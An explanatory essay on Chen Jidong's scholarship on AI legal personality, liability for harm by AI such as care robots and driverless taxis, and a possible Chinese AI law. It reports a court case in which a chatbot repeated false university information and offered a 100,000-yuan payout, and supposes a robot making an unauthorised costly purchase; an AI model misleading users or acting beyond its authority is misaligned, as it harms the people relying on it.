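# Chen Jidong on AI legal personality, liability and the design of a Chinese AI law

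## Who Chen Jidong is and the legal ideas his work uses

Chen Jidong (陈吉栋) is a Chinese legal scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai who writes about artificial intelligence and law, mostly in Chinese. The main questions in his field are whether an AI system can be a legal person, who pays when AI causes harm, and whether and how China should write a comprehensive AI law. Such a law would be a single national statute for AI in general, in place of separate rules for particular services or sectors.

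*On the Legal Personality of Robots* (论机器人的法律人格), published in May 2018 in the social sciences edition of the Journal of Shanghai University, argues that AI remains a thing in law, but that the law may count it as a person in specified situations. The journal's online entry gives the address of Shanghai University's law school but no author's name, so Chen's authorship is less certain than for his 2026 paper. If he wrote the 2018 paper, he probably worked at Shanghai University then and moved to Tongji later. Chen's *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?* (制定即消亡?, 2026) discusses the danger that an AI law will be out of date once enacted. The fourteen-page paper appeared in the year's first issue of the Journal of Shanghai Institute of Socialism, in a section on the "intelligent revolution" and global governance.

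Tongji's law school has approached AI largely through private law, which covers contracts, property and compensation between private parties. By the end of 2021, the school had listed the fifteenth seminar in a series called "Civil Code and Artificial Intelligence". Individual sessions covered the limits of freedom of contract, car insurance based on customers' driving data, and deep reinforcement learning, a machine-learning technique.

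### A care robot, an order and a broken wrist

Suppose an elderly woman rents a care robot from a care company. A manufacturer built the robot's body and a software firm developed the AI that runs it. One morning the robot detects that household supplies are low and orders more online, choosing a brand that costs three times what she would have paid. A week later the robot reverses down the hallway and knocks over a visiting neighbour, who breaks a wrist.

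The shop wants its money and the neighbour wants compensation. Whom they can sue depends on how the law classifies the robot.

### Legal subjects and legal objects

Private law distinguishes legal subjects, which it treats as able to hold rights and owe duties, from legal objects, which are things that subjects own, use or trade and which hold no rights. Chinese civil law recognises as subjects individual human beings, "legal persons" such as companies, and certain organisations without that status, such as partnerships. The woman, the neighbour and the four businesses are therefore subjects, while the sofa and the robot are objects. Legal personality is the status of being a legal subject, and it has little to do with personality in the everyday sense.

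The line between legal subjects and objects does not depend on intelligence or consciousness. The law treats a company as a subject and a dog as an object, even though the dog has a richer mental life. A newborn baby is also a full legal subject and can inherit a house, though a guardian has to sign and act for the baby. Lawyers separate the capacity to hold rights, which the baby has, from the capacity to exercise them through one's own acts, which comes later.

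A company counts as a legal person partly because human beings act for it. When a director signs a lease, the law attributes the signature to the company, so the company has a will of sorts, supplied by people. It also has its own property. If the care company fails, its creditors can claim what the company owns, while its shareholders normally lose no more than they put in. Legislators accept this arrangement because it lets people pool money, trade under one name and limit what they risk.

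Both sides in the argument over robots can use the company as a precedent. Opponents argue that a company's decisions can always be traced to the will of the people behind it, whereas nobody decided that the robot should buy the expensive brand. Supporters answer that the company shows how freely lawmakers have added new legal subjects when they had a reason to. The abstract of the 2018 paper supports them on this point, stating that civil law has tended to admit more kinds of subject and that legal technique is no obstacle to admitting robots.

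The comparison gets difficult with property. Suppose the robot were a legal subject and acted as the woman's agent, with authority to make contracts on her behalf. If it exceeded that authority, she could refuse the purchase. Supporters of robot personality like this result because people would trust a care robot more if its bad bargains did not automatically become their debts. But the shop would then turn to the robot for its money, and the robot has none. The neighbour would have the same problem. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, a study of whether AI can be a subject of civil law, proposes a fund from compulsory insurance, which would do for an AI what registered capital does for a company. This is workable in theory, but a person or a business would have to pay the premiums, so the cost would still fall on the human side. Shi finds no urgent need for the change while existing law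 can still handle the cases.

Political events, as well as philosophical questions, prompted the debate. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, the resolution raised the question of whether robots need a new legal category and listed a specific legal status for robots among the long-run options to consider. Lawyers call such a status electronic personality. Five months later China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which called for clarity about the "legal subject" in AI and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. The Chinese phrase can refer either to an AI that is itself a subject or to the people and companies responsible for one, and academics read it both ways.

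In *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, an analysis of legal personality for intelligent robots, Sun Zhanli (2018) expected the law to move through stages. Sun regarded early AI as a tool and held that a robot would need its own consciousness and the ability to express an intention before it could acquire personality. Sun thought that robots with a fictional personality might appear in an era of "strong AI". Sun in effect sets stricter conditions for robots than the law has set for companies, since a company by itself meets neither condition and relies on people to think and speak for it.

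"Fictional" here refers to a legal fiction (拟制), a rule that treats something as what it is not for a stated legal purpose. For example, when an inheritance is at stake, Chinese law treats an unborn child as already able to hold rights; if the child is stillborn, the law treats that ability as never having existed. Nobody who applies this rule believes that a foetus owns property in general. The 2018 paper relies on the same device. Because a legal fiction can be narrow, the law could treat the care robot as a legal subject only for the shopping order.

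### What tort liability does

The shop has a contract, or at least believes it does. The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved and so has to rely on tort liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm even where there is no contract.

Tort law starts by leaving a loss with the person who suffers it. The neighbour with the broken wrist bears the hospital bill and lost wages unless there is a legal reason to make someone else pay. Usually the reason is fault, meaning that someone's carelessness caused the injury. The law accepts other reasons for some kinds of harm. Product liability makes producers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product, and a manufacturer can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

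The defendant has to be a legal subject, because a tort judgment is an order to pay and an object cannot owe money. As long as the law treats the robot as an object, the neighbour has to look for a defendant among the woman, the care company, the manufacturer and the software firm. Each can plausibly blame another. The woman did not build the robot, the care company did not write the software, and the software firm may reply that the AI worked as designed until the care company changed a setting. There are, if anything, too many candidates, and the difficulty is proving which of them is at fault, though people sometimes call this a responsibility gap.

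### Doctrinal interpretation

According to its subtitle, the 2018 paper is a discussion based on 法释义学 (doctrinal interpretation), which means answering a legal question by interpreting the law in force rather than designing new law. Chinese authors also call this 法教义学, and both terms translate the German *Rechtsdogmatik*.

In the case of the broken wrist, a lawyer using this method would start with the closest rule in force, such as the one on defective products, and take its terms one by one. Is a rented robot a "product"? Is the software part of the product, or a separate service? If the robot's behaviour changed after an update, did the defect exist when the manufacturer sold it? Where no rule fits, the lawyer may argue by analogy, for instance from the rule that makes an animal's keeper liable for the injuries it causes. Each answer has to be one that a court could give now, without new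 legislation. A doctrinal answer to the question of robot personality therefore has to begin with "no", because the law in force lists its subjects and robots are not among them. Any departure from that answer has to use devices that the law already contains, such as the legal fiction.

In *人工智能时代的法律议论*, an article on legal argument in the age of AI, Ji Weidong sets out two extreme views of how much freedom an interpreter has. The first, which Ji associates with doctrinal scholarship, is that interpretation is mechanical and completely controlled by rules and strict deduction. The second, which belongs to the critical legal studies movement, is that interpretation is entirely subjective and follows the interpreter's preferences, state ideology or the political interests of the ruling group. The care robot shows why neither view is adequate. The word "defect" does not settle whether learned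 behaviour that nobody foresaw is a defect, so somebody has to make a judgement. But a judge cannot give the word any meaning they like, and the manufacturer's lawyers will hold the court to earlier cases.

Scholars of Chinese AI law have disagreed about method. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, argued that the research had taken an anti-intellectual turn. Liu's example was criminal law, where publications had surged since 2017, perhaps encouraged by the State Council's plan, and where the most conspicuous growth was in theories of AI's criminal liability. Liu argued that much of this work merely stuck "AI" and "law" together, inventing false problems or mistaking ordinary questions of how courts should apply existing rules for fundamental ones. Liu also argued that it abandoned the doctrinal method by presenting matters of policy and technology as legal theory.

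By Liu's standard, the neighbour's injury is probably a question of applying tort law, and a theory of robot personhood is unnecessary. This criticism has force because nothing in the story so far requires the robot to be a legal person. It has less force for the shopping order, because contract law requires somebody's intention to buy and the robot chose the goods without asking. Liu's argument also leaves a limit in place: doctrinal interpretation can establish what existing law requires, but it cannot by itself decide what a new statute should contain. The 2018 paper announces a doctrinal method, but the 2026 paper is about legislation, which that method cannot settle alone.

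### How the three questions connect

If the robot is legally an object, a human being or a company must answer for what the robot does, and the law has to identify which one. Courts can do that case by case under general tort rules, or a comprehensive AI law could do it in advance.

Chinese academics have written drafts of a possible AI law, which have no official force. One comes from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It defines three roles, all filled by "individuals or organizations". Developers design algorithms and train models, providers supply AI commercially or to the public, and users use it. AI itself is defined as a kind of automated system, including the devices in which it is embedded. The draft never raises the question of legal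 personality, but its definitions imply that AI is a thing people develop, provide and use, not a legal person. Article 7 makes those people responsible for their own activities.

In the care robot's case, the software firm is a developer, the care company is most likely a provider and the woman is a user. Article 66 makes developers and providers liable in tort when their AI harms an individual and they have not met their duties under the law, unless they can prove they were not at fault. This puts the burden of proof on the businesses, so the neighbour, who cannot inspect the software, does not have to show who was careless.

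The draft defines developers as those who do only AI research and development, so the manufacturer of the robot's wheels and arms may fall outside Article 66. The article also leaves out users such as the woman, so a claim against her would have to rest on ordinary tort law. A second scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, also covers users. It specifies situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for the misuse of AI tools.

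Article 66 also does little for the shop, whose complaint is about an unpaid bill. That half of the example has become more pressing with the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users with little supervision. Tongji's law school devoted its fifth symposium on AI and law to agents in June 2026. Chen is not among the speakers named in Fudan University's account of the day, *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026), but several of them addressed problems the care robot raises. Feng Fan, a legal expert at the technology company Ant Group, divided agents into those that provide information, those that perform tasks for someone and those that act physically on the world. The care robot belongs to the second group when it shops and to the third when it reverses down the hallway. Long Weiqiu of Beihang University wanted a clearer boundary between the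 liability of an agent and that of the large model underneath it. Lin Huanmin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University called for rules on when contracts made by agents are lawful and what remedies their users have.

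## Whether a robot can be a legal person

According to its abstract, the 2018 paper argues that robots are not legal subjects under the law in force, but that civil law has kept admitting new kinds of subject, so no technical legal obstacle prevents China from admitting robots. The paper criticizes foreign theories that class robots as objects, either as products or by analogy with animals, because they do not work for machines that are rapidly becoming more intelligent. It also criticizes foreign theories that class robots as subjects, either as agents acting for someone or as electronic persons, because AI is still "weak". (Weak AI usually means a system that handles particular tasks, while strong AI would match human intelligence generally.) The paper therefore keeps AI an object in principle and uses a legal fiction in specified situations, partly to prepare for future AI.

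### Admitting new subjects

Hardly anyone in this debate claims that robots are already legal subjects. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018) argue for a fictional personality in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*, and they start from the same gap in Chinese statutes.

The claim about legal technique is more contested. Shi supports it by arguing that the current list of legal subjects is a poor guide to the future one, because lawmakers once denied full status to slaves and women, and created companies when commerce needed them. Shi also cites governments that seem to have started adding machines to the list. Japan entered Paro, a robot pet for elderly people, in a household register with its inventor as the father. American officials told Google that its self-driving system could count as a "driver". Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017.

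These cases prove little. As Shi notes, Sophia seemed intelligent in interviews because a team had planned them. The American letter is more useful, but on a narrower point. The officials were interpreting the word "driver" in vehicle safety standards, and their reading did not let the software own property or owe debts. This is close to the idea in the 2018 paper, because the machine takes the place of a person under one rule but remains a thing under the others.

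In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, Feng Jie (2019) argues from legal theory that robots cannot become legal persons as companies did. Feng holds that a legal subject must be able to understand its rights and duties and to choose or adjust its conduct accordingly, and that there must also be a good policy reason for giving it that status. Slaves met the first condition, but slave-owning societies still refused them the status.

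A company meets the factual condition through the people who act for it. It meets the policy condition because separate personality serves human beings by limiting shareholders' losses, keeping the company's assets away from their personal creditors, and stopping investors from withdrawing their money when the business is in trouble. Feng Jie finds nothing equivalent in a robot. Human beings built it, but it does not consist of them, and no director acts for it. When a robot acts, the law instead looks for a human being to answer for the act, as it does with a dog.

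Feng Jie adds that robots, like animals, learn only from consequences. A chimpanzee will leave another's banana alone if its keeper beats it for taking one, but it does not learn that taking the banana was wrong. Feng Jie thinks a machine that adjusts to rewards and penalties is in the same position and cannot have duties in the legal sense.

Shi points out that the law also recognises people who cannot form legal intentions, such as newborn babies. This is a good reply, though it is not in the 2018 abstract. Feng Jie could answer that guardians act for babies, as directors do for a company. But a legislature could also appoint a human supervisor for a robot and attribute the supervisor's decisions to it. So the 2018 paper seems to be right that legal personality for robots is technically possible. This is a modest claim, because a legislature can attach personality to almost anything. Feng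 Jie's second condition is harder to meet, since it requires a reason for doing so.

### Robots as products or animals

The 2018 abstract's reason is that the object theories are falling behind the technology, but it gives no example of a case where they produce the wrong result. Under either theory, a human being or a company pays. Both theories are harder to apply to a robot that learns, because nobody may have foreseen what it would learn.

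But animal keepers have always had to deal with unpredictable behaviour. In Sun's summary, the American scholar F. Patrick Hubbard suggested treating autonomous robots like children or animals, with users having a duty to supervise them. A more capable robot would then need a more careful user, but its legal status would not change. Scepticism about robot personality often accompanies work on liability, as it does in Xie Zhengshan's *对机器人“法律人格论”的质疑* (2020).

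The best defence of the 2018 paper on this point, which Chen does not make, is that animals do not buy things. The law has rules for dog bites but none for purchases made by animals. The object theories therefore look adequate for the neighbour's broken wrist but incomplete for the shopping order.

Even the order can be explained without creating a new legal person. Shi argues that the law could treat a program's output as an expression of intention derived from the human will behind it. Shi means the designer's will and uses the idea to argue that an AI could be a legal subject, but the idea supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If the order expresses the elderly woman's intention, because she chose to let the robot shop for her, then she is the buyer and the robot is merely her means of buying.

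### Weak AI and electronic persons

The European Parliament raised the idea of electronic personality for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that the robots themselves would make good any damage they caused. *Tool or Colleague?* rejects the premise that robots are autonomous, calling it dubious. The 2018 paper objects on the more temporary ground that AI was not yet strong enough.

The strength of this objection depends on what "weak" means. Feng Jie defines weak AI as a system that follows rules written in advance by programmers, and strong AI as one that can derive its own rules from data. By that definition strong AI was already emerging in 2019, and Feng Jie still denied it legal personality. In Sun's stages, by contrast, the answer can change with the technology. Sun expects lawyers to move from treating robots as tools, to asking whether humans still control them, to turning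 to a legal fiction. The question about control resembles a view Sun attributes to the legal scholar Wu Handong, that robots under human control are not independent enough to be legal subjects. Sun infers that a robot outside human control might be.

The 2018 paper and Sun therefore disagree about timing. Sun associates fictional personality with strong AI, while the 2018 paper proposes using it when AI is still weak. The paper then has to explain why weakness is a reason to refuse electronic personality but not fictional personality. A defender could correctly reply that a fiction does not need to match the facts, but the same defence would cover electronic personality, since an electronic person would also be a fiction, just as a company is on Feng Jie's account.

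The real difference is scope. An electronic person would have a standing ability to hold property and be liable for damage, while the fiction in the 2018 paper would apply only in some situations. Yang and Zhang also speak of a fiction, but their proposal is much closer to electronic personality. AI systems would register as companies do and have an independent legal personality, partly to settle who owns what they produce.

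Feng Jie argues that no halfway status is possible because an entity either is a legal subject or is not, and only the number of its rights can vary. This objection weakens the 2018 paper less than it first appears to, because on Feng Jie's view an entity with a single right is still a legal subject, and Chinese law already contains a subject of roughly that kind.

### The foetus as a model

Article 16 of the Chinese Civil Code protects the interests of a foetus in matters such as inheritance and gifts. If a man dies while his wife is pregnant, the heirs must reserve a share of the estate for the foetus. The child keeps the share if born alive, and the other heirs divide it if the child is stillborn.

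The fiction is narrow, but its limits are not entirely clear, because the article lists inheritance and gifts only as examples. *Approaches for Dealing with the “Natural Person” in the Chinese Legal System* (2019) reports that Chinese courts often face disputes over injuries before birth. A rule for robots that also gave only examples would lead to similar disputes.

The 2018 abstract does not mention the foetus, but a robot rule could follow the same pattern. The law would treat the care robot as the woman's agent when it buys household goods. For every other purpose, the robot would remain a thing that the care company owns and rents out. A court could not simply adopt such a rule by interpretation, because the legislature wrote the fiction in Article 16. Extending that fiction to robots would probably take a statute.

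Under Chinese agency law, the woman can refuse a purchase outside the robot's authority unless the seller had good reason to believe the robot was authorised to make it. An online shop that has filled the same robot's orders for a year might well have such a reason, and the woman would then have to pay. If the shop acted in good faith but had no such reason, it can claim from the agent, so the robot would owe money.

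The foetus is no longer much help as a model here. Article 16 gives it benefits but not debts. The rule protects someone who will soon have interests of their own, and it is needed only for the months until birth. A legal fiction for the robot would have to impose debts on an entity with no evident interests, for as long as the machine is in use.

### What the robot could own and owe

Shi explains how a robot could have assets. It would be a new kind of civil subject but still belong entirely to its owner, who would hold whatever it earned and could dispose of it. The compulsory insurance would start when the robot leaves the factory. If the robot injured someone, the insurance would pay first, and the earnings held by the owner would also be available. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil dealings,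 and an owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for all the consequences.

Under this scheme the neighbour could sue the robot for the broken wrist and collect from its insurer. The scheme would help the shop less, because Shi designed the insurance for torts and an unpaid bill is not a tort. Shi also makes the robot's earnings available to creditors only when the robot has committed a tort. The scheme therefore helps more with the injury, which the object theories already handled fairly well, than with the contract.

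Feng Jie concludes that insurance and compensation funds make legal personality for robots unnecessary. Drivers already have to insure their cars, and the insurance pays out without the car being a legal person. If producers, owners and users set up a compensation fund, the fund itself can be a legal person and pay victims. Giving a robot separate assets could even leave victims worse off. Feng Jie imagines a pet owner who sets aside a sum as the pet's "independent property" and tells someone the pet has bitten that they can't get more than that sum. A care company could do the same with a robot.

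Supporters can reply that shareholders enjoy this protection too, and that society accepts it to encourage investment. Feng Jue's Japanese-language article on the assets available to pay for self-driving car accidents (*自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*) considers a proposal of this type, in which makers, developers and drivers would finance a fund and the car would receive an "instrumental" personality. Feng Jue puts the burden of proof on the supporters, who have pointed to the similarity with companies without showing that the new status is necessary. This seems fair, because Shi's insurance rules would work almost unchanged if the statute described the robot as insured equipment.

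It is also unclear which thing would be the legal person. Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定*, object that AI can be copied, lacks individuality and so cannot act in its own name. If ten thousand care robots run the same software, the debtor could be one robot's body, its copy of the program, or the model they all share. Registration could settle this by attaching legal personality to one serial number or account, but a software update might then substantially change the registered "person" without changing its registration.

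### Which situations would qualify

The 2018 abstract does not define the "specified situations". This matters because a legal fiction that covered all contracts and injuries would in effect be electronic personality.

*论人工智能体法律人格的考量要素*, a 2019 article by Peng Chengxin and Chen Jidong, comes closer to providing a test. According to Shi's summary, it also criticizes both the subject theory and the object theory, which makes it somewhat more likely that Chen wrote the 2018 paper. The 2019 article sets two substantive conditions for personality. The AI must have property and a capacity for will, meaning that it can create new algorithms on its own or escape the constraints of existing ones. Lawmakers would also have to consider a formal requirement such as registration. These conditions do not identify the transactions in which a machine that meets them would count as a person.

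Sun suggested a more definite answer, that autonomous robots might first hold particular rights such as copyright, with the benefit going in effect to the public domain. This would be a very limited legal fiction, and the robot's lack of money would not be a problem because it would owe nothing.

A 2024 article, *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, compares AI agents to children instead of to a foetus, and proposes treating them as persons of limited capacity under guardianship. In Chinese law, a ten-year-old can make small purchases suited to the child's age and understanding but needs a guardian's approval for larger ones. Under the same rule, the care robot's routine orders would be valid, and the woman could reject the expensive brand if the robot was not competent to buy it. Guardians must also pay for harm their wards cause when the ward's own property doesn't cover it. The neighbour could therefore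 sue a defendant able to pay, but that defendant would be a human being or a company, as it is today.

*人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, a later defence of the fiction theory, accepts that the status needs limits. Legislation would have to cover how an AI becomes a legal subject and ceases to be one, who supervises it, what it owns, how it bears liability, and how to prevent and remedy harm. Needing so many rules undercuts the main attraction of the legal fiction, which was its simplicity.

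### Contracts made by AI agents

The 2018 paper's premise that AI is weak quickly became outdated. Agents can now work through long tasks, and ordering household supplies is among the easier ones. If weakness was the main reason to refuse AI electronic personality, the case for refusing it is now much less convincing. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents to become legal subjects in fact through the decisions they make, and to use contracts and courts when they cooperate or compete with others. Kolt is writing about AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive work, and being a subject in fact does not give an agent legal status. Even so, the agents Kolt describes are very different from the tools lawyers had in mind in 2018.

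Contract law has so far covered automated transactions without creating new legal persons. Sun describes two American model statutes of 1999 that recognised "electronic agents", programs that can start or answer a transaction without human review, but did not count them as persons. China's E-Commerce Law, passed a few months after the 2018 paper appeared, makes a contract concluded through an automated information system binding on the party that uses the system. The legislature wrote that rule before software could choose between brands on a customer's behalf, so it may not fit such cases well. On its face, though, the rule makes the woman the buyer. Her remaining complaint would be against the care company, for supplying a robot that ignores prices.

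Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, reaches a similar result for contract law generally. Zhai finds that existing doctrines are flexible enough to handle the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of contracts formed by AI, and unexpected outputs without a special regime. This seriously challenges the 2018 paper, because a fiction seemed most useful for the shopping order in the example.

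The Tongji symposium of June 2026 mostly discussed agents in similarly practical terms. Lin Huanmin called for rules on agent contracting and, according to Fudan University's account, Liu Yun of Tsinghua University wanted clarity about the legal effect of what agents do together and about when the law should recognise their transactions. Suppose the care robot bargains with the shop's agent and no person sees the price until the delivery arrives. Two parties still chose to use the agents, but it is harder to say what either of them agreed to. Huang Daoli, of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, proposed separate tracks for technical identity and legal attribution. The first could record which agent acted and the second which person answers for it, so an agent could have a traceable identity while remaining a thing in law. The account records no proposal to make agents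 legal persons.

Some scholars would deny AI legal personality however capable it becomes. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, criticise the debate for weighing usefulness against the state of the technology while neglecting what makes something a subject, a status they reserve for human beings. Outside China, scholars are still discussing legal personality as a fiction. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, compare keeping all future AI systems as objects with creating fictional legal persons for those that are "suitably advanced" and "individuated", and ask which approach would keep the law most coherent in the long run. The requirement that a system be individuated raises again the problem of ten thousand robots with the same software.

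It is unclear whether Chen would still defend the 2018 position. If the test he and Peng set in 2019 is read literally, one of today's agents that writes its own program to compare prices has created a new algorithm, so it may already meet part of the condition about will. But the agent has no property, and under the same test the care robot would remain an object until the law gave it property.

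## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

There is little evidence of Chen's own view of liability. The abstract of the 2018 paper criticizes product liability and the analogy with animals, but it does not mention cars or propose a rule on who should compensate a victim.

The paper's principle that AI is an object does not settle which person or organisation has to pay when, for example, a care robot breaks someone's wrist, or whether the victim must prove that somebody was careless.

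A recent Chinese judgment shows what the starting point means in practice. According to 浙江法治报's *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026), a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university in June 2025, and it gave false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. Liang then pasted in the university's admissions information. The chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested a lawsuit, and Liang sued the company behind it for 9,999 yuan.

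The court held that an AI is not a civil subject and cannot act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative, so the offer did not count as the company's promise. The limited fiction in the 2018 paper would need the kind of status this court refused, which is another reason to think that adopting it would take a statute. That left Liang with a claim in tort. The company answered that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing.

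### A pedestrian and a driverless taxi

The rules are most developed for cars. Shanghai's 2021 measures on testing and using intelligent connected vehicles (智能网联汽车) define them as a new type of car that senses its surroundings, exchanges information with other vehicles, the road and the cloud, and can eventually replace the human operator. The measures divide automated driving into conditional, high and full automation.

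Suppose a driverless taxi in Shanghai's Pudong New Area turns right and hits a pedestrian on a crossing, causing losses of 1 million yuan. A taxi company owns and runs the car, a carmaker built it, and a software firm supplied the driving system. Compulsory insurance pays up to 200,000 yuan and the taxi company's commercial policy up to 500,000. These figures are illustrative.

### Ordinary fault

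Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, anyone who harms another person's rights through fault must pay for the damage. The pedestrian could sue any of the three businesses on this basis but would have to prove the carelessness, the loss and the causal link between them.

This is manageable if the taxi company ignored a warning about worn brakes, but much harder if the cause lies in the driving software. When a system learned from data, there may be no line of code that corresponds to the decision to keep turning. The pedestrian would have to show that a careful developer would have trained or tested the system differently, and most of the evidence belongs to the developer.

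In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu nevertheless defends fault as the general rule for AI, and rejects a wider product liability and legal personality for AI. Wu argues that fault lets a court assess in detail what each party did, which is an advantage once the court has the records but does little for a pedestrian who cannot get them.

### Product liability

Under product liability, the pedestrian does not have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove a defect, a loss and a causal link between them. Articles 1202 and 1203 of the Civil Code allow the pedestrian to claim from the producer or the seller of a defective product, and a seller who pays can recover the money from the producer if the producer caused the defect. The taxi company sells rides rather than cars, so the pedestrian would claim from the carmaker or whoever sold the car.

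A crash alone does not prove a defect. China's Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger or, where safety standards exist for the product, a failure to meet them. Human drivers also hit pedestrians, so a court would need something to compare the taxi with. It could choose a careful human driver, a competitor's system or the same system after its next update, and the answer might depend on which it chose.

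Whether the software is itself a product is also debatable. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on updating product liability for AI, argues that a product need not be tangible and that even the information an AI produces may qualify. If courts accepted this, the pedestrian could sue the software firm directly as a producer. Otherwise the carmaker would pay the million yuan and then try to recover it from the software firm.

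Software updates cause a further problem. A producer can escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation, or that the science of the time could not have revealed it. Suppose the carmaker delivered the taxi in March, the software firm changed how the taxi handles right turns in June, and the accident happened in July. The carmaker could say that the car was sound in March. A developer of software that keeps learning could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn.

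The article on updating product liability would narrow these defences. Courts would take updates and self-learning into account, and producers might have to monitor their products after sale. Courts would also presume causation in some cases, because it can be hard to tell whether the AI's behaviour or the user's caused the harm. *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, written under China's earlier tort statute, goes further and would make designers liable without fault alongside producers. It would also require the defendant to prove that the design was not defective. This last change would probably matter most for the pedestrian, because the software firm would have to disclose its own records to win.

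### Motor-vehicle liability

The pedestrian would do best to start with the rules on traffic accidents. Under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, compulsory insurance pays first, up to its limit. The vehicle's side must then cover the rest of the pedestrian's loss, even if the pedestrian cannot prove fault. If the vehicle's side proves that the pedestrian was at fault, it pays less, and at most 10 per cent if it was not at fault itself. It pays nothing if the pedestrian caused the collision on purpose.

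Applying this rule requires little knowledge of the software. The traffic police can establish from a video that the taxi failed to give way at a crossing, as they would for a human driver, without knowing why the system did it.

When nobody is driving, it is unclear who counts as the vehicle's side. The Civil Code generally makes the user of a car liable when the user is not the owner, but it would be odd to treat a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi as its user. Within Pudong, Shanghai People's Congress' *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) require the enterprise to which the vehicle belongs to pay first if the vehicle's side is liable. The enterprise may then recover the money from the developer of the driving system, the vehicle manufacturer or an equipment provider that is responsible. Such enterprises must have independent legal personality and insurance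 before they can put cars on the road, so the pedestrian has a legal person to sue.

In the example, the compulsory insurer pays 200,000 yuan, the commercial insurer 500,000, and the taxi company the remaining 300,000. If the software caused the accident, the taxi company can try to recover its 300,000 from the software firm, and its commercial insurer may be able to pursue the 500,000. Each still has to prove a defect, fault or a breach of contract. The hard questions about learned behaviour remain, but businesses with engineers and contracts argue about them after the pedestrian has been paid.

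The figures would change if the pedestrian had been looking at a phone and the court reduced the liability of the vehicle's side by 20 per cent. The compulsory insurance would still pay 200,000. The vehicle's side would owe 640,000 of the other 800,000, with 500,000 coming from the commercial insurer and 140,000 from the taxi company. The pedestrian would bear the remaining 160,000.

The Pudong rules also deal with evidence. Within two hours of an accident, the company must upload video of at least the 90 seconds before it. It must also report software upgrades that may affect how the car works, and submit a new safety declaration after a major change to safety performance. So there should be a record of what the June update changed in the March car, and when.

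This arrangement has two weaknesses. The company writes the analysis of its own accident, although officials take part throughout. It also has to keep the accident records for only one year, while the ordinary time limit for civil claims in China is three years. A pedestrian who sues in the second year might find that the company no longer has the records.

### The 2026 draft traffic law

The Pudong rules apply only on designated roads in one part of Shanghai. On August 25, 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress first read a draft amendment to the national traffic law. The amendment would bring automated driving into national legislation for the first time. According to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, the draft distinguishes cars that can continuously perform every driving task without a driver from cars that only help with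 certain manoeuvres. A car using driver assistance remains an ordinary car in law, and the person at the wheel remains its driver.

If a traffic violation occurs while a car's automated driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer is responsible. If the function is off, the human driver could be responsible instead. A manufacturer that blames something else has to provide the evidence.

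In Pudong, by contrast, the police deal with the owner or manager of the vehicle for traffic violations. If the taxi failed to give way, the taxi company would be responsible for the violation under the Pudong rules, and the carmaker would be responsible under the national draft. Neither rule names the software firm whose system made the turn.

Responsibility for a traffic violation is also different from the duty to compensate the victim. The draft would extend compulsory insurance to autonomous vehicles and encourage manufacturers, importers and owners to buy commercial insurance. But Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that they do not fully address civil compensation or product liability. The draft therefore makes it clearer who is responsible for a violation than who must pay the pedestrian the remaining 300,000 yuan.

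Zheng also pointed to the handover between human and automated driving as an unsolved problem, and warned that carmakers could deactivate the system or tamper with it to avoid liability. This problem can arise even in a taxi with an empty driver's seat, because Pudong requires companies to have emergency staff who can take control of the car. If one of them took control a second before the collision, the carmaker could argue that automated driving was no longer active. In Pudong, that argument should not defeat the pedestrian's claim against the taxi company, but it could determine whether the company gets its money back from the carmaker.

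### Liability for animals as an analogy

Under Article 1245 of the Civil Code, the keeper or manager of an animal is liable for the harm it causes, even if they were not at fault. They can reduce or avoid liability by proving that the victim acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A person bitten by a dog has to prove the bite and the injury but doesn't have to explain why the dog bit them.

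Under this analogy, the company would be the taxi's keeper. It would owe the pedestrian the full million, with its insurers contributing, and the software's opacity would not block the claim. The animal rule is useful to victims because of the same unpredictability that the 2018 paper treats as a problem.

A court would still have trouble using the analogy. Article 1166 of the Civil Code allows liability without fault where the law provides for it, and the law does so for animals, not robots. The analogy is unnecessary in the taxi case because the traffic rules already cover it. It would help the neighbour with the broken wrist more, since a care robot in a hallway is not a motor vehicle, but the legislature would probably have to write the rule.

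The analogy also doesn't cover the taxi company's claim against its software supplier. An animal's keeper who pays may recover from a third party whose fault caused the injury, but there is no counterpart to the supplier in the case of a dog. The taxi company would have to rely on contract or product liability, and would again face the question of whether the learned behaviour was a defect.

### If the taxi were a legal person

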